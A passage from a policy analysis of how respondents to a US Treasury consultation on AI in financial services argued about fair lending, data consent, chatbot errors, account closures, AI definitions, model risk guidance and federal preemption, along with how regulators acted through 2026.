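Miller agreed that no exemption existed but argued that banks already manage the risk. The business unit that uses a model is responsible for it, a separate control team checks it, internal auditors review the process, and government examiners inspect the bank. Miller reports that this system has generally helped banks find and reduce fair lending risks. However, Miller gives no figures and acknowledges that testing a complex model for disparate impact can be slow and expensive. Smaller banks often lack the resources for this testing, and their suppliers may withhold the necessary details. Miller's argument is therefore more convincing for large banks that build their own models.

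Consumer groups thought relying on firms to check themselves had already failed. Williamson points to the no-action letters the CFPB gave Upstart in 2017 and 2020. The agency relied on the company's own account of its testing, and it was an advocacy group that found the problem with education data.

The consumer groups' case is strongest on detecting discrimination, because a rejected applicant knows only about her own refusal, while the lender has the records that could reveal a pattern. If regulators wait for complaints, a biased model may operate for years before anyone has enough evidence to challenge it. The AFR Coalition therefore wanted independent testing before lenders deploy a model, regular audits afterwards and the immediate withdrawal of models that violate consumers' rights. It called this a rights-based approach because regulators would have to prevent violations, not just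 make them less likely. The Consumer Federation of America compared testing before deployment to the approval of new medicines.

Testing a model before use delays any benefit it would bring, and the consumer groups say little about this. In the earlier example, every month of delay would keep the lender on the model that approves fewer Black applicants. A reviewer would need to compare a new model with the one it replaces, as well as with an ideal standard.

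The two sides judged a 2024 rule on automated home valuations differently. An inaccurate valuation can leave a buyer without a mortgage, or paying for insurance she doesn't need. Six agencies required lenders to have controls to ensure that valuation models comply with anti-discrimination law, but let each lender decide how. Miller praised this flexibility because it allows controls to change with the technology. Williamson noted that the rule gives homeowners no right to sue, so its value depends on how vigorously regulators enforce it.

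### Consent to the use of data

Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a firm can generally share a customer's personal information with unaffiliated companies unless the customer opts out. An opt-in rule would require the customer's consent first. Treasury had noted in the RFI that AI may weaken the opt-out, because a firm can infer things about one person from data on others. Opting out doesn't prevent those inferences, and the customer may not know what data the firm is using.

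Williamson argued that consumers should knowingly consent to the collection and use of their data, that firms should use it only for the purpose the consumer agreed to, and that nobody should pay more for refusing. The National Consumer Law Center had earlier examined information from four data brokers and found that it was full of errors and that people had no easy way to correct it.

Miller wrote that banks were working to keep generative AI's use of personal information consistent with what they had told customers, but warned that too many controls on training data could waste the benefits of AI. If few people opted in, a fraud model might have too little data to recognise unusual payments, and the people who agreed might differ from those who did not. One possible compromise is to let firms use data for security without asking but require permission to sell it or use it for marketing.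 Even under an opt-in rule, a firm could use the data of people who agreed to draw conclusions about those who refused, a problem Treasury described.

The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact focused on security. They suggested that regulators use their powers under the Act to require outside audits of AI at all institutions and simulated attacks on the systems of the largest ones. These measures could help prevent data theft, but they would not give customers more say over how firms use their data.

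### Chatbots that give wrong answers

The American Fintech Council praised chatbots for giving customers personal help at any hour and freeing staff for harder problems. The CFPB had found that chatbots may give incorrect information, fail to resolve disputes and create privacy and security risks. Generative models can "hallucinate", or produce false information that looks convincing.

Miller answered that human employees also make mistakes, and described ways to reduce a chatbot's errors. A bank can have the system look up relevant passages in the bank's own documents before answering, and instruct it not to answer if it lacks enough information. Miller acknowledged that looking up documents helps only if they are accurate. The letter also mentioned Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024.

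Both sides thought human staff should handle complex questions. Consumer groups doubted customers would be able to reach them, because firms may use AI to cut staff. The problem is most serious in debt collection, where a wrong answer can lead someone to pay money they do not owe. In a 2023 survey by the credit bureau TransUnion, 11% of collection agencies said they used AI and another 48% were developing or considering it. Williamson quotes a supplier of AI voice systems that promised to make millions of calls within minutes. People in debt could face far more calls, even if every call were accurate.

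### Accounts closed on suspicion

Banks must look for signs of fraud and money laundering, and they may need to freeze an account before stolen money disappears. Miller reports that banks mention efficiency gains from AI most often in these areas. Williamson accepts the need for fraud controls but describes what happens when they catch the wrong people. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts between 2011 and 2016, based largely on an automated fraud detection system. After reports of extensive fraud, Bank of America froze 350,000 unemployment benefit cards in California, including many held by people with legitimate claims.

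These cases involved older automated systems, but a more accurate model can produce the same problem because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers are committing fraud, and its model catches 90% of them and flags only 1% of everyone else. The bank will flag 900 fraudsters and 9,990 innocent customers. If it closes every flagged account without further checks, about 11 of every 12 people who lose their accounts will be innocent.

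Customers whose deposit accounts are refused or closed have fewer rights than rejected borrowers. A deposit account is not credit, so ECOA does not require the bank to explain its decision. The bank must notify the customer under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it relied on a consumer report. The CFPB argued that companies selling fraud scores are typically subject to that Act, which would entitle more people to notice. A bank that has reported a customer to the government for suspicious activity is not allowed to tell the customer.

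Williamson proposed that regulators clarify what banks can say without revealing such a report, for example that they closed an account because of possible fraud. Regulators could also treat a blocked withdrawal as an error under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which would give the bank a deadline to investigate. The Consumer Federation of America wanted a person to review every account application that an AI system rejects. It also thought AI might help banks, through better data, to recognise legitimate customers who lack the usual documents.

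## What rules did respondents ask for, and what has government done since?

Treasury's December 2024 report contains two sets of recommendations, which are easy to confuse. One chapter describes six government actions that many respondents supported, including clearer data standards, stronger consumer protection and consistent federal rules. Treasury's own recommendations are more cautious. Jensen and Laxton give five:

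- Governments, regulators and the financial sector should keep working together, at home and abroad, on consistent standards for AI.
- Officials should study gaps in existing regulation and possible harm to consumers, and consult on solutions.
- Financial regulators should keep coordinating on improvements to risk management frameworks and, where appropriate, clarify what they expect of firms.
- Firms and agencies should share more information about AI in finance, to develop data standards and spread good practice.
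- Firms should check that each use of AI complies with existing law before they deploy it, and check again as needed.

The first four mostly call for more coordination and study, and the last restates firms' existing duties. None of the five takes a position on whether federal law should displace state law, one of the main disputes in the letters.

Treasury published the report a month before President Trump took office. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for much of Treasury's work on AI. His administration set out its own policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In February 2026, Treasury released two documents on financial AI, which officials linked to that plan. Several later steps resemble what respondents had asked for, but this does not show that the consultation caused them.

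### A shared definition of AI

Respondents broadly agreed that agencies should use the same definition of AI, but disagreed on what it should be. Many accepted the RFI's definition but suggested that Treasury also consider those of the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Some wanted a standard-setting body to supply the definition. Others said the RFI's definition was too broad because it included traditional statistical models, which they thought an AI governance framework should not cover.

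Suppose a bank has scored loan applicants with the same kind of formula since the 1990s. The formula fits on one page. It gives each of a dozen facts about the applicant a fixed weight and adds up the results. It counts as AI under the RFI's definition because its prediction influences a real decision. If regulators required an impact assessment for every AI system, the bank would have to write one for this formula.

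A narrow definition also has drawbacks, because simple formulas can discriminate just as complex models can, and a lender could avoid the rules by choosing a model just outside the definition. The OECD and EU definitions might not settle which models are covered. Both describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and lawyers could disagree about whether an ordinary statistical formula does that.

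Firms that operate in several countries had a practical reason to want a shared definition of AI. If a model counts as AI in Frankfurt but not in New York, the firm has to keep two inventories and explain the difference to two regulators.

The AI Lexicon, one of the two February 2026 documents, is a shared glossary of AI terms for the financial sector. It can help a bank's lawyers, engineers and examiners understand one another, but it does not change any legal definition. The RFI took its definition of AI from an executive order that is no longer in force, but the definition remains in law because the order had taken it from a federal statute that is still in force.

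The vocabulary changed again in September 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and existing rules and contracts can keep their wording, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one.

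In a document from late 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines "super intelligence" as everything the statute calls AI, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The term can therefore refer to a credit-scoring model, although researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The added phrase doesn't help a bank decide which of its systems are covered.

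### Clearer guidance on managing risk

The ABA and 21 state associations wanted bank regulators to update their 2011 model risk management guidance and clarify how it applies to AI. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, bankers associations offer recommendations for AI policy, risk management* (2024) reported that the groups wanted the new version to spell out who is responsible for what when a bank uses a supplier's AI, because a bank may be unable to oversee all of it. They also insisted that regulators take public comment first. Guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners had used the 2011 version to review banks, so its wording affected what banks had to do in practice.

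Other respondents thought the existing guidance already dealt with some of the risks. The 2011 version, for example, called for a rigorous assessment of the data behind a model, which is as relevant to machine learning as to older methods.

Respondents asked whether a firm would satisfy financial regulators by adopting the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, applies to any industry and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Respondents said it was unclear whether financial regulators used it at all. They supported a version for the financial sector, which NIST and Treasury would develop together.

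The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the other document of February 2026, comes close to meeting that request. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial institutions. A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, then works through the control objectives for that stage, each describing a result the firm should achieve. There are 230 objectives in all, but a community bank testing one product has a shorter list than a bank that uses AI throughout its business.

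This framework is also voluntary. The institutions that helped develop it know how banks work, but they have an interest in keeping its demands manageable. The framework leaves the respondents' main question open, because only a regulator can tell a bank whether following it is enough.

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version, set out in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers testing, validation, governance and products from suppliers, but the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not following it.

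The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because, the agencies say, both are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies to a machine-learning credit score but not to a chatbot built on a large language model. Some respondents had feared that AI rules would also cover ordinary statistics. The 2026 guidance has nearly the opposite scope, covering statistical models but not the technology that had prompted many of the questions.

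The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time, including a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. One respondent had asked Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network for more guidance on AI in that area.

The ABA had wanted public comment before any update. The agencies cited supervisory experience and "industry feedback" as a basis for the new guidance. They also announced that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. The ABA praised the guidance anyway, and ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes its approval of the planned request. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is less favourable, arguing that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially agentic AI.

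The change also weakens one of the ABA's arguments. In 2024 the association told Treasury that banks deserved an exemption from duplicative AI laws because no other industry was examined for compliance with model risk expectations. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law, but they no longer criticize a bank solely for ignoring the model guidance.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Its 16 components include data, testing, cybersecurity and suppliers. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a basic program that can start payments may need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

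That principle should please the community bankers who had complained to the ABA about examiners asking them to explain software code. Examiners who follow it would start with what an AI system is allowed to do and what happens if it goes wrong. They may ask how AI affects familiar risks such as credit risk or fraud, but they should not treat it as a separate category of risk.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. In one, a person approves an output before the bank acts on it. In the other, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Approval is safer for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a large payment, but a bank that screens millions of card transactions a day cannot have an employee approve each one.

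Banks still have no binding standard for generative AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, though it gives them an idea of what examiners may ask. The framework is also for the OCC's own examiners, so it does not meet respondents' request for a consistent approach across agencies.

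In September 2026, the umbrella group for state regulators published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of U.S. banks, so many community banks may encounter this version first. Later that month, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's dangers to the financial system. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

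### State laws and a federal standard

The ABA and the state associations asked Congress for AI laws that "clearly preempt burgeoning state requirements". Preemption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Without it, a bank that lends in 30 states could face 30 sets of rules for one credit model. One state might require an annual audit, another might require a notice to every applicant, and a third might define AI so narrowly that its law doesn't cover the model. Respondents worried especially about smaller firms that operate across state lines.

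Jensen and Laxton report that many respondents wanted consistent federal standards, which is a weaker request than preemption of state law. Congress could set minimum standards and let states add to them, as it has often done in consumer law. Firms would then have the same basic duties nationwide but still have to follow stricter state laws. The ABA wanted federal law to set the maximum as well as the minimum, but the summary does not show how many respondents agreed.

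Insurers objected to federal regulation of their use of AI, arguing that states already regulate insurance and that existing state law is sufficient. They pointed to the model bulletin on AI that state insurance regulators adopted in December 2023, which 18 states and the District of Columbia had put into effect by December 2024. Federal law also favours their position, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 a federal statute does not override state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance.

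The insurers' example also shows the limits of voluntary coordination among states. A year after the regulators' association adopted its bulletin, most states had not yet adopted it. An insurer operating nationally had a common text to work from but could still face expectations that differed from state to state.

Consumer groups had asked Treasury for stronger protection than existing law provides. A preemptive federal statute would serve that aim only if it were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced, and people in the strictest states would have the most to lose. Many state privacy laws already defer to a federal statute by exempting data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The CFPB concluded in November 2024 that these exemptions may leave people's financial data with less protection than their other data. Some respondents wanted states to keep the exemptions, while others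 preferred a single data law covering every industry.

Congress has not adopted the ABA's proposal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law.

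In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption would cover laws related to the development of AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Banks mostly use models that other companies developed, and many of the state requirements that concern them, such as what a lender must tell an applicant, apply to the use of AI. The draft might therefore leave those requirements in place, and any it did displace could return after three years.

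Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to survive the Democrats' success in the November 2026 midterm elections, but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Such a standard might add to banks' obligations, which the ABA did not intend when it asked Congress to take the lead.

### The same rules for banks and non-banks

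Respondents noted that firms offering the same service can face different standards, since the model risk guidance applies only to banks. Fair lending law applies to all lenders, but some respondents thought regulators enforced it less evenly outside banking because they do not examine all lenders the same way. Respondents feared regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to the least supervised firms.

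Respondents proposed two ways to treat banks and non-banks more equally. Some wanted Congress or regulators to extend the banks' model standards to non-bank firms. The ABA wanted to exempt banks from new AI obligations that duplicate their existing ones, so that any new law would mainly affect their competitors. Either would narrow the difference, but only extending the standards would give non-banks' customers the safeguards that bank customers were supposed to have.

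Treasury recommended further study of such gaps. The gap in model supervision has since narrowed because the 2026 guidance is less demanding of banks than the 2011 version and still does not apply to non-banks.

The letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2024) gives the Republican view in Congress. The chairman, Patrick McHenry, and six subcommittee chairmen signed it, all of them Republicans, although the committee also had a bipartisan working group on AI. They opposed economy-wide AI laws and wanted each industry's regulators to keep control, using rules that apply regardless of the technology used. They also favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out new products while a regulator observes.

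The signatories supported "activity-based regulation", which in principle would treat a bank's loan and an online lender's loan alike. But they did not propose extending the model guidance to online lenders, and they warned that a one-size-fits-all approach would stifle competition. Their views on data were closer to those of the consumer groups. They thought customers should be able to stop a firm from collecting their data or ask it to delete what it holds. One signatory, French Hill, became chairman of the committee in January 2025.

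### Power to examine suppliers

Some respondents wanted regulators to examine AI suppliers directly. The federal banking agencies can already examine some suppliers, but the National Credit Union Administration has lacked this power over credit unions' suppliers since a temporary law expired at the end of 2001. A bank regulator might therefore inspect an AI company's service to a community bank, while a credit union using the same product has to rely on its contract with the company.

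The Financial Stability Oversight Council asked Congress in its 2024 annual report to give the relevant agencies adequate powers to examine service providers and enforce the rules against them. Treasury mentions this request in a footnote to its recommendation for further study, which is the closest any of its five recommendations comes to a specific change in the law. The House Republicans did not address these powers in their letter. They agreed that small institutions depend on outside AI products, but asked regulators to adapt their guidance on suppliers to the needs of those institutions.

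Regulators have started to revise that guidance. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists an interagency statement on supervising certain services and a proposal on third-party risk management, which the agency opened for public comment on 11 September 2026. Banks can therefore comment on the third-party guidance before it becomes final, as the ABA had wanted for the model guidance. New guidance could clarify what a bank should ask of an AI supplier, but the credit union regulator would still need an act of Congress to examine suppliers directly.
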